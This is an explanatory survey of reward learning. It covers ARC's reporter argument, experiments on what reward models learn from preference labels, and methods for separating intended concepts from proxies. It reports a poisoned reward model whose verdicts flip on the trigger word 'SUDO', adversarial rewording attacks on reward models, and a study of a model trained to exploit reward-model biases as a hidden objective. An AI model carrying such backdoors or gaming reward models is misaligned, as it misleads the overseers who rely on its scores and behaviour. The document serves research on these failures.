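Some overseers might accept a slower learner in exchange for a guarantee. One argument, written in reply to ARC's request for comments on the problem of the vault and the diamond, tries to show that even a modest guarantee would imply something incredible. It considers a method that receives correct labels on a limited set of easy cases and returns a reporter, which answers a yes-or-no question about the world. The method meets two conditions:

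- The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- It answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

Because a "yes" is never wrong, the overseer can add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. The second reporter goes beyond the enlarged set to another new case, which the overseer also adds. The process can stop only when no cases remain or when no available network computes anything useful about those left. If a useful network can always be found, the overseer can start with a small set of easy labels and end up with an oracle that answers the question correctly in every case.

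Its proponents use the example of a dog to show what is strange about this. Suppose an AI system proposes an operation that would turn the dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing wrong with the dog and be baffled when it died. A careful reporter must therefore not answer "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" merely because the dog resembles the healthy dogs in its data.

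But the reporter must be free to ignore harmless changes, such as the dog moving across the room or turning round, or the diamond being replaced by an equally good mirror image. To know which changes matter, the reporter has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds. The labels covered only factual questions about easy cases, so it is unclear where that knowledge would come from. A reporter that stopped before the difficult cases would also need it to know where to stop. The proponents suspected that no method could meet both conditions using labels from a limited set of cases, but they did not find a proof.

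One objection to the repetition is that a gain in every round does not guarantee that the process reaches every case. Suppose people can label essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter could handle slightly longer ones by deleting one blank space from the end, then two in the next round, and so on. Each round would add new cases, but the reporter would never learn to judge an essay over the limit that ended in a word.

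Small errors would also accumulate. If each new "yes" had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 were all right would be about 37%, and for 500 under 1%. The proponents suggest training several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting a "yes" only if all of them agree. If two reporters each erred independently in 1% of cases, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000. But reporters trained on the same easy cases may share their errors, and a critic described an unlimited number of reporters that all fail on the same 1% of cases.

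Other critics argue that the reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "unclear" when the diamond has been ground to dust, and a cautious planner could choose among plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. Repeating the process might then extend the easy set to everything that follows securely from it and stop there. The proponents reply that recognizing an unclear case can itself require knowledge of people's values. The mirror-image dog supports their reply, because its owner would see nothing unclear about it.

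The most basic objection is that training on a reporter's labels for new cases cannot justify any new conclusion, because those labels depend only on what the original data and the reporter's own assumptions already implied. The proponents largely accept this, since they meant the oracle as an absurd consequence rather than a plan. They add that if the original labels implied enough, the repeated steps might amount to one long calculation of what those labels implied.

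One critic offered a proof that labels on easy cases are not enough to teach the intended concept. Two possible worlds could agree on every easy case and differ on a later one. A reporter that never wrongly says "yes" must answer "no" to the later case in both worlds, so it can never learn the difference. The proponents objected that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary learning. Someone who labels pictures of cats and dogs might have had another distinction in mind, yet people regularly learn one another's concepts from a few examples.

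People can identify the intended concept from yes-or-no labels because they already share most of their concepts and purposes. A language model trained on human writing may have acquired some of this background, such as the fact that owners want their dogs to be able to eat. That knowledge would come from the text rather than the labels. But the text also contains many human mistakes and a good deal of flattery, and it doesn't guarantee that a "yes" is always right.

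## What experiments on trained reward models have found

Knowledge from pretraining could lead a reward model to the intended concept, but only experiments can show whether it does. Researchers have compared reward models' scores with features of the answers, reworded answers to see whether the scores change, and examined the models' internal activity. In simulated tasks, where they know the true reward, they have also trained policies on the learned scores and measured how the policies performed.

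If changing an answer's tone or length changes its score, the reward model may have learned an accidental correlate, or it may be reflecting how raters judge answers. To tell which, researchers need to know how people would judge the same altered answers, and few studies have collected those judgements.

### Which features raise the score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, each with 435 million parameters. The project trained the first on comparisons of web-based answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the second on the same data plus Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so any difference between the two should mostly reflect what the second learned from Anthropic's labels.

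Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended ones, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward model's score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

Before training on Anthropic's data, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text. After training, it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this raised the predicted chance that a rater prefers the harmless answer of two otherwise identical ones from 30% to 89%. The advantage of eloquent text fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, which lowered the predicted preference for it from 80% to 69%. Training on Anthropic's labels therefore made the model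 favour harmlessness, an intended feature, much more and rely less on style. This is some of the clearest evidence that binary labels can teach what the overseer meant.

The remaining 0.81 points are harder to interpret. Eloquence may have accompanied good answers by accident, raters may have chosen answers for their eloquence, or eloquence may be a legitimate part of helpfulness. The regression gives the same result in all three cases. That result also depends on GPT-4 Turbo's marks, and Revel and colleagues found that some of these changed when another language model did the marking.

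The first reward model gave the higher score to the answer the rater had chosen in 57% of pairs, and the second did so in 74%. The next table divides the pairs by whether each model matched the rater's choice. Its last column covers only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo rated one answer better than the other.

| First model | Second model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
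| Matched the rater | Matched the rater | 48% | 86% |
| Did not match | Matched the rater | 26% | 74% |
| Did not match | Did not match | 18% | 34% |
| Matched the rater | Did not match | 8% | 47% |

Revel and colleagues call the 26% of pairs on which the second model disagreed with the rater *alignment resistance*. The name makes the result sound worse than it is, because the model agreed with the rater on 74% of pairs, and disagreement between raters may limit agreement on this data to about 75%.

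The disagreements were not all random, though. Where neither reward model matched the rater, GPT-4 Turbo also rejected the rater's choice about two thirds of the time. The simplest explanation is that the rater made a mistake and the models did not reproduce it, which would be a point in favour of the reward models. Another is that all the models learned the same misconception from similar text. Revel and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the pretraining data. They also report that GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs, which suggests that much of the dataset provides little information about either concept.

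Finally, they had a small language model change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while preserving the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the rewriting made a chosen answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected answer rose by 13%. Making a rejected answer more positive had a similar effect. This dependence on tone is small, and some raters might have switched too, since nobody asked people to judge the rewritten pairs.

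### Length, formatting and agreement with the user

Length was among the first proxies researchers measured in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during RLHF. They also trained policies with a reward based only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved on their evaluations. The second result raises doubts about the evaluations as well as the reward models, because the judges evidently favoured length too.

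*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness or flattery of the user. The models favoured the answer with more of the feature in more than 60% of cases, and they disagreed with people in about 40%. In the training data the researchers examined, these features correlated slightly negatively with human choices but clearly positively with the choices of a strong reward model.

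If the raters had liked long or jargon-filled answers, people and models should have favoured them about equally. The gap between people and models therefore suggests that training amplified features that only happened to correlate with the raters' choices. But the people who judged the test pairs may have been more careful than the raters whose labels trained the models, which could also explain the gap.

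Reward models' preference for answers that agree with the user seems to reflect the raters' own judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the human comparisons and found that matching the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. A model that learned to reward such answers would be predicting its labels correctly.

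Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict from a preference dataset what a model trained on it would learn. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under DPO, the change in an answer's probability during training acts as its score. The results therefore show what a policy learned from the comparisons, and apply to reward models only by analogy.

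They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on example answers. They examined the comparisons with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are inactive on any given text. They grouped these features and recorded which groups were more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones. After DPO, they checked whether the same groups had become more active in the model's own answers.

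The predictions were accurate for features that appeared throughout the dataset (R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). They were less accurate for features tied to a particular kind of prompt (R² of 0.58), probably because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The trained model learned some clearly unwanted behaviour from the comparisons. It used more bold text, emoji, tables and dashes. It added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented. It also refused fewer harmful requests, as did three other models of up to 70 billion parameters. These models refused fewer harmless requests too, which suggests that they had learned from the comparisons to comply more in general rather than to judge better what is harmful.

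DPO had a narrower effect on agreement with the user. It made the model more flattering when users proposed speculative ideas in physics, and Bhalla and colleagues traced this to a small group of comparisons. On general tests of sycophancy, DPO changed little because the model already scored high after training on example answers, so the comparisons were not the main source of the problem.

High R² values show that a model learns whatever separates chosen from rejected answers, but not why those differences were in the data. The Allen Institute for AI, which released the dataset with its Olmo 3 models, built many of the pairs by taking the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Heavy formatting in those pairs might come from the larger model's style rather than from any rater's preference.

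In another experiment, the researchers planted the correlation themselves, so the proxy is certainly an accidental correlate. They altered 5% of the example answers and comparisons so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins. This was enough to make the trained model mention goblins in half of its answers to a set of standard test questions, almost none of which called for them.

### Rewording an answer without changing its meaning

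A reward model that has learned the intended concept should give the same result when only the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests this on four models. Two are Skywork models with top results on RewardBench. The others are Beaver-7B, which was trained for safety, and Poisoned-Reward-7B, which comes from a security experiment in which other researchers deliberately corrupted part of its training data.

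The test pairs come from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The researchers kept only the pairs that a reward model ranked correctly, then tried to reverse the ranking in two ways.

The researchers first tried paraphrasing. They calculated which five words or word pieces in each answer most influenced the score, and had GPT-4o reword those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the verdict reversed. In a separate test, they added a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of sentences. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that these changes reversed.

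| Reward model | Harmlessness, paraphrase | Harmlessness, added sentence | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 41% | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 38% | 33% | 64% | 72% |
| Beaver-7B | 53% | 76% | 60% | 99% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 31% | 27% | 28% | 24% |

These figures come from a deliberate search for failures, so an ordinary paraphrase would reverse far fewer verdicts. Even under this search, three of the four models kept most of their correct verdicts on the harmlessness pairs. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers, so the worst cases matter to anyone who trains a policy.

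The experiment shows that the models rely on wording, but it shows less clearly where that reliance comes from. A hurried rater might believe the added sentences' claims about an answer's safety, in which case the models would be reproducing the rater's judgement. The paraphrases also changed more than single words. In one example, the measured opening of some advice about drinking became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which some people might like less.

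The TruthfulQA columns warrant particular caution because, even before any rewording, both Skywork models scored the right answer higher in only 28% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models may have rewarded the style of the wrong answers, which language models had written. Some labels may also have been wrong, because answers were labelled using an automatic measure of similarity to a reference, which could have rejected a true answer that was worded differently.

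The poisoned model was the most accurate of the four on both datasets before any changes and the hardest to mislead by rewording. Yet inserting the word "SUDO" before the answer reversed 92.5% of its correct verdicts on the harmlessness pairs and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. The people who poisoned its data had taught it to judge normally except when that word appears. The network learned this arbitrary exception from corrupted labels, and no test without the trigger word would have revealed it.

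The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause. For the larger Skywork model on harmlessness pairs, a classifier using the autoencoder's features distinguished reworded pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy, while one using the model's raw activations reached 50.9%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that reward models rely on a small set of features that predict preferences well but are easily disturbed.

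Part of that accuracy came from recognizing GPT-4o's style. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording. The features that distinguish reworded text also may not be the ones that reversed the verdict. Suppressing them corrected some of the reversed verdicts, which is better evidence that they affect the score, but it also made some correct verdicts wrong.

### What the pretrained network contributes

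Reward models trained on the same labels can still score words differently if they were built on different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares ten open reward models using lists of words that psychologists associate with particular values. Models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as ambition and success, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, which covers warmth and belonging. The difference remained when the researchers used the same preference data and training procedure for both. It also matched differences in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to the same words.

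These models learned from the same labels, so neither a correlate in the labels nor the raters' judgement can explain the difference between them. The labels must not have determined how these words ranked, and pretraining did. The scores are for isolated words, so they do not show how much the bias would affect the ranking of complete answers.

In an earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) traced some failures on complete answers to a similar source. They trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 such shifts in eight categories. In each test, the model had to pick which of two responses followed the instruction better. Because a model might fail only for lack of Spanish or mathematical ability, they compared each result with the accuracy the same model could reach after training on up to 650 examples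 of the new kind. A model that scores 60% where it could have reached 80% has used 75% of its ability.

A reward model built on LLaMA-30B, a Meta language model, generalized well in some tests. After training to judge answers to Python programming questions, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. After training on text versions of easy visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, it reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones. These results alone would suggest that the model had learned what it means to follow an instruction.

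Other distribution shifts used prompts where following the instruction differs from writing what a person would probably write. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that would earn the money. They also favoured responses that imitated human cognitive biases.

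Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models typically preferred responses with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. This preference would partly explain their successes as well as their failures. ChatGPT wrote many of the worse responses after being told to fail the instruction subtly, and a failed response is often a less predictable continuation of the prompt. A reward model that learned to prefer predictable text on Python prompts could therefore also pick the better response on history prompts, without any concept of instruction-following.

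Raters' mistakes are an unlikely cause, because the researchers built most pairs to have one clearly better response, and a student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels. Predictability is better described as an accidental correlate that pretraining had made especially easy to use. On the 15 hardest shifts, methods that read the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training but still scored near or below chance on six. The models date from 2023, and newer ones have had much more training in following instructions, so these rates may no longer apply.

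### A policy that knows the reward model's biases

A reward model's biases matter mainly because a policy can exploit them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied an extreme case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit all but a few of these biases.

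The finished model also exploited the biases the researchers had left out, which it had only read about. It had learned something like a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, rather than just a set of separate habits. The experiment shows that a language model can make the generalization Eli Tyre feared, to "do what gets good ratings". It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the list of biases and rewarded the model for using it. The biases were also fictional, so the experiment provides no evidence about what real reward models have learned.

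Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to identify it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

### Simulated tasks where the true reward is known

Simulated robot tasks have a formula for the true reward, unlike all the language-model experiments above, where researchers had to decide what counted as a better answer without one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three such tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program compared pairs of runs by their true reward, and a small network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true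 reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so the problem was not poor reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

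Tien and colleagues also identified what went wrong. In the feeding task, the policy should bring the spoon as close as possible to the person's mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the network could learn to reward reducing the signed difference between the two positions instead of the distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, faster movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the training runs, and the policy spun the arm repeatedly.

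The correlates the model learned were accidental, because the labels came from a program that made no mistakes, not from people. When the researchers hid the joint angles and speeds, which do not affect the true reward for reaching, performance improved dramatically but test accuracy rose only slightly. In other experiments, accuracy was misleading, and one learned reward with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

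Random errors in the labels and a simulated rater who skipped every pair in which both runs were bad both made the policies worse, while test accuracy stayed high. Skipping those pairs makes the labels easier to predict but leaves little information for learning how to rank bad behaviour.

In one version of the feeding task, the reward model could observe everything that mattered, including the food, and the policy trained on it succeeded 97% of the time. When the reward model could not observe the food, success fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model's lack of information.

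In the scratching task, the robot had to touch the right place, move far enough from its previous point of contact and avoid pressing too hard. The reward model did not learn to combine these conditions, even with complete information, more data and larger networks. Its performance improved greatly once the researchers gave it an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This supports the hope that labels work better when a network already represents the intended concept. The networks here had only two small hidden layers and no pretraining, so a modern reward model might have learned the concept without that input.

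A reward model that learns the wrong rule does not always produce a bad policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to reproduce the true reward directly, which should be easier than learning it from binary labels. In one simple game, an agent on a grid receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. The agent covers the block on arrival, and the network learned to give a reward of 1 whenever no goal block was visible.

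Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with scenes they made by hand. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, it gave a reward close to 0 even if the agent had reached the first. Yet a policy trained on this reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored slightly higher than not reaching one.

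A similar shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network's output depended most on the score shown on the screen. In Breakout, it depended on the ball instead, because the displayed score changes one step too late to reveal the reward. Hiding the Seaquest score made the learned reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward.

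The shortcut in the grid game would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed every goal block when the agent touched it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go straight to that object and never earn a true reward again.

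## Methods for telling the concept from its proxies

Michaud and colleagues exposed the shortcut in the grid game by adding a second goal to the scene, but only someone who already suspected the shortcut would have thought of that test. Researchers have proposed ways to find such shortcuts automatically and to stop a reward model from relying on one that someone already suspects. Most of these methods work on features that correlate with the concept by accident, but few help when the labels contain the raters' own errors.

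### Noticing that the labels fit two rules

In a much-repeated story that is best treated as a fable, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well after so few photographs that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American one under cloud, and that the network was measuring brightness. In another version, the network looks for tanks hidden in a forest. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the story a parable but adds a similar case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory. His colleagues had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the air bubbles in the slides.

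Taylor and colleagues want a learner that can detect that its data contain no Soviet tanks under cloudy skies and ask the user about that case. They call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. An active learner, which chooses its own questions, can ask the wrong kind of question, even though active learning seems suited to the problem.

Suppose the network classifies tanks by image brightness, on a scale of 1,000 levels, and queries the user to find the level at which "American" changes to "Soviet". Halving the range each time takes about ten queries, which might all be plain grey rectangles. The user sees no tank in any of them and answers "not a Soviet tank" ten times, so the network ends up labelling only the very brightest images as Soviet tanks. The queries have set its brightness threshold but taught it nothing about tanks. A single photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud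 would have distinguished the two rules, because the user would label it Soviet and the brightness rule would not.

Locating a rule's boundary assumes that the basic idea of the rule is right. Noticing a rival concept requires comparing that idea with a second one. For example, a reward model that had learned to reward length could select answers of 400, 450 and 475 words for labeling and never select a short correct answer.

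An active learner avoids this mistake if it keeps every plausible hypothesis and these include both the concept and the proxy. A Bayesian learner with a variable for the relevance of light would be unsure about a Soviet tank under cloud and would ask for a label. But Taylor and colleagues note that getting the right variables is difficult in practice. They also consider conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. An ambiguous image should then receive both labels. This guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones. A brightness rule is never wrong on images like the training photographs, so it could output one label every time and still meet the guarantee. The assumption also fails if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once they hear about the classifier, much as a policy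 changes its answers in response to a reward model.

### Making the learner produce the rival

Another method is to train several reward models on the same labels, starting from different random weights, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But if brightness is by far the easiest rule to learn, ten networks will probably all learn it and agree with one another. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that such ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the models had also been pretrained separately.

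*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains one network with several outputs, each of which must fit all the training labels. To make the outputs disagree, it penalizes them for making statistically dependent predictions on unlabelled examples from the setting where the network will be used. If those examples were photographs of both kinds of tank in all weathers, one output could follow brightness and another the type of tank. The user then labels a few examples on which the outputs disagree and keeps the output that gets them right.

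This method can remove an accidental correlate that nobody had thought of, provided the unlabelled examples include cases where the correlate and the concept would give different labels. One of the outputs must also learn the concept. If length, formatting and correctness all fit the labels, a network with two outputs might learn length with one and formatting with the other. A rater who misjudges the deciding cases would still choose the wrong output. But there are few such cases, so the overseer can have experts check each one thoroughly, which would catch errors caused by haste.

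In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for disagreement between the reward model and the policy it is about to train. They sample several answers to a prompt and record each answer's reward and its log probability under the policy. They convert both to standard deviations from the average for that prompt, and the difference is the conflict score. An answer with a reward two standard deviations above average and a log probability one below average has a conflict score of 3. People label the answers with the highest conflict scores, and developers retrain the reward model on those labels. In one of the paper's examples, neither model had training data on environmental damage. The reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, but the policy assigned that answer a low probability. Liu and colleagues report that labelling a small set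 of such conflicts improved results on two tasks.

Their method requires no list of suspected proxies, but it treats agreement between the policy and the reward model as safe, on the grounds that the policy was good to begin with. A bias that they share produces no conflict. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models often favoured text that a language model assigns high probability. A reward model whose score was the policy's log probability would have a conflict score of zero on every answer, so people would never see its mistakes.

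### Asking about features in words

A robot can also ask its question in words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug across a table. The person wants the mug kept upright, close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from people, but attending to all four at once is hard. If the person concentrates on keeping the mug upright, its distance from the laptop will vary widely between demonstrations, and the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it.

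The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variance with simulations in which a program either pursued the feature or ignored it, to infer which features the person most probably neglected. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and the person gives more demonstrations with that in mind. When the robot learns the reward, it weights the new demonstrations more heavily for the neglected feature and the old ones more heavily for the others.

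Merker and colleagues tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after an explanation improved the learned behaviour by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of true rewards. Demonstrations given without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after only watching the robot perform the task made it worse by 0.016. The differences are small but statistically significant. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the study tested the value of the explanation but not the robot's ability to find the gap. Simulations tested detection separately, and targeted requests generally did better than requests about randomly chosen features.

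The method addresses cases where a model has the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. It needs a list of features in advance, although a language model can remove irrelevant ones. It can also miss the situation in the tank story, because a feature that the setting keeps nearly constant has low variance whether or not anyone is attending to it. The study used demonstrations instead of binary labels, but a developer with comparisons could do something similar by counting how often each listed feature conflicts with the others. For example, if the more accurate answer is less clear in only 12 of 10,000 pairs, the developer knows to collect more pairs of that kind.

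### Changing the comparisons

An overseer who suspects a particular proxy can add comparisons that break its link with the intended concept. If the confident answer is correct in 950 of 1,000 pairs, adding 900 pairs in which it is wrong reduces the accuracy of always choosing the confident answer to 50%. Finding and labelling those 900 pairs takes a lot of work, and they may differ from the originals in other ways. It takes less work to edit only the suspected property of an answer and train the model to treat the two versions as equally good, which is called a tie.

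*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) studies ties in direct preference optimization, which scores an answer by its change in probability. It explains why more data from the same source would not help. A proxy gains weight if it predicts the winner directly, as when the safer answer usually contains more emoji, or if it accompanies a feature that matters, as when longer answers contain more facts. Both patterns come from the data source, so a larger sample would reproduce them.

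In a tie, each version counts as the winner half the time. If m is the gap between the two versions' scores, the average loss is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. The force with which training reduces the gap is ½ tanh(m/2), or 0.38 for a gap of 2 but only 0.05 for a gap of 0.2. A tie is therefore nearly useless if the model is already almost indifferent between the versions. Moya and colleagues first train a model without ties, measure the gap on every candidate tie and keep those with the largest gaps. They prove that, for a simple class of models and a normal distribution of edits, this choice gives the largest average reduction in reliance on the proxy of any method that uses only the gaps. The proof covers small amounts of tie training.

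The method was tested on a language model with 1 billion parameters. In the first task, the model recommended one of two hotels. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and a random element. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, tended to accompany the better hotel in training and the worse one at test time. In the second task, the safer of two answers was always right. It usually contained more of a certain emoji than the other answer in training, and less of it at test time.

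| Accuracy after the pattern reverses | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emoji | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Much more of the problem remains unsolved for emojis, even though deleting an emoji is about as clean as an edit can be.

In both tasks the researchers had planted the proxy, so they knew which edit would change only the proxy. Length and confidence are harder to isolate. If an editor halves the length of a proof and drops two necessary steps, labeling the two versions a tie teaches the model that the steps don't matter. If an editor makes a hesitant answer confident, the new version may overstate the evidence. Moya and colleagues leave open the problem of how to construct reliable ties.

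Ties can reduce the effect of raters' errors as well as accidental correlates, because the overseer declares them without relying on raters' judgment. Suppose raters choose the polished version of a false answer over the plain version 80% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels gives polish an advantage of 1.39 points. Adding one tie per label lowers the combined preference to 65% and the advantage to 0.62. With nine ties per label, the advantage falls to 0.12. It never reaches zero, because the ties only dilute the misleading labels. The method also requires the overseer to know that polish misleads the raters.

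### Asking raters for reasons

When raters explain their preferences, they identify the property they were responding to. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for some toys. In every comparison, the person chooses a large red box over a small blue one. More comparisons like this would fit "large" and "red" equally well. Adding the reason "because the box is larger" favours "large" without anyone having to find a large blue box.

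The ReCouPLe method turns the sentence giving a person's reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's behaviour. It divides each score into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. One loss trains the part tied to the reason to predict the person's choice, and another penalizes the remainder for predicting it. Suppose the reason is size, and the large red box gets 2 points for size and 3 for colour, while the small blue box gets 1 and 0. The totals of 5 and 1 give the right preference, but most of the gap comes from colour, so a small red box would get 4 points and a large blue one only 2. A strict version of ReCouPLe penalizes the square of the difference in the remainder, here 3² = 9, which pushes the colour scores together. A looser version requires only that the reason account for more of the gap than the remainder does.

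The next table shows the share of simulated comparisons that reward models predicted correctly after the researchers swapped the misleading colours. In the first test, the robot had to pick up the larger cube. In the other two, the background colour was correlated with better behaviour during training.

| Task | Verdicts only, one task | Verdicts only, several tasks | With reasons, strict | With reasons, looser |
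|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up larger cube | 54% | 60% | 82% | 63% |
| Push | 23% | 37% | 71% | 79% |
| Push with a wall | 11% | 23% | 76% | 90% |

The strict version reached 78% on the cube task with reasons on only a quarter of the pairs. Wording the same reason in different ways raised its accuracy from 82% to 87%. Training the model to predict which option the reason favours, without separating out the remainder, helped much less and reached 62%.

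The reasons may not account for all of the improvement. The network has to learn from the same data what "larger" refers to, and if every larger cube is red, it could represent redness along the direction for "larger". In these tests, the training data always included a second task with the colours reversed, and the same reason applied to both. A developer whose data contained only one kind of task would not have that safeguard. Hwang and colleagues also generated all the reasons by program, so they always came from the features that produced the preference. Reasons written by people would be less reliable. A rater who liked an answer for its fluency may sincerely report that it was more accurate, and the reason then repeats the error in the label. A reason can still be easier to check than a label. If the rater writes "because it cites a study that supports the claim", the overseer can look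 up the study.

### Scoring against a rubric

With a rubric, the overseer writes down the criteria in advance, and a person or a language model judges the answer on each one. A rubric can set weights that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. If the overseer values accuracy twice as much as clarity and raters score the two separately, the developer can apply the weights 2 and 1 directly, even if no pair in the data involves a trade-off between them. Separate scores also let the developer see when a policy's total has risen only because its clarity scores have.

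The usual objection to rubrics is that they cover only the properties someone thought of. Suppose a rubric for medical answers awards points for stating the dose, listing interactions with other drugs and advising when to see a doctor. An answer that does all of this and supports it with an invented clinical trial gets full marks. The overseer can add a criterion about sources once someone notices the invented trials, but a policy in training may then develop another fault the rubric omits. A general criterion such as "overall quality" would cover the omissions, but someone has to judge it, and that judgement can depend on a proxy just as an ordinary label can. Judgements of specific criteria can also depend on proxies. For example, a grader checking for "lists interactions with other drugs" may give the point for any list that looks medical.

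A rubric helps most when the overseer can name the important properties and check each one. It can correct wrong weights and keep known correlates out of the judgment. It can also reduce raters' errors if the criteria prompt checks they would otherwise skip, such as opening the cited source.

### Restricting what the score may use

Some methods change the network instead of the labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a model that divides the network's representation of an answer into two parts. It calculates the score from the first part only, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. The second part is meant to hold irrelevant features, such as length or flattering phrases. An additional output is trained to predict the raters' choices from the second part, while the rest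 of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. A further loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, so that the network cannot discard everything.

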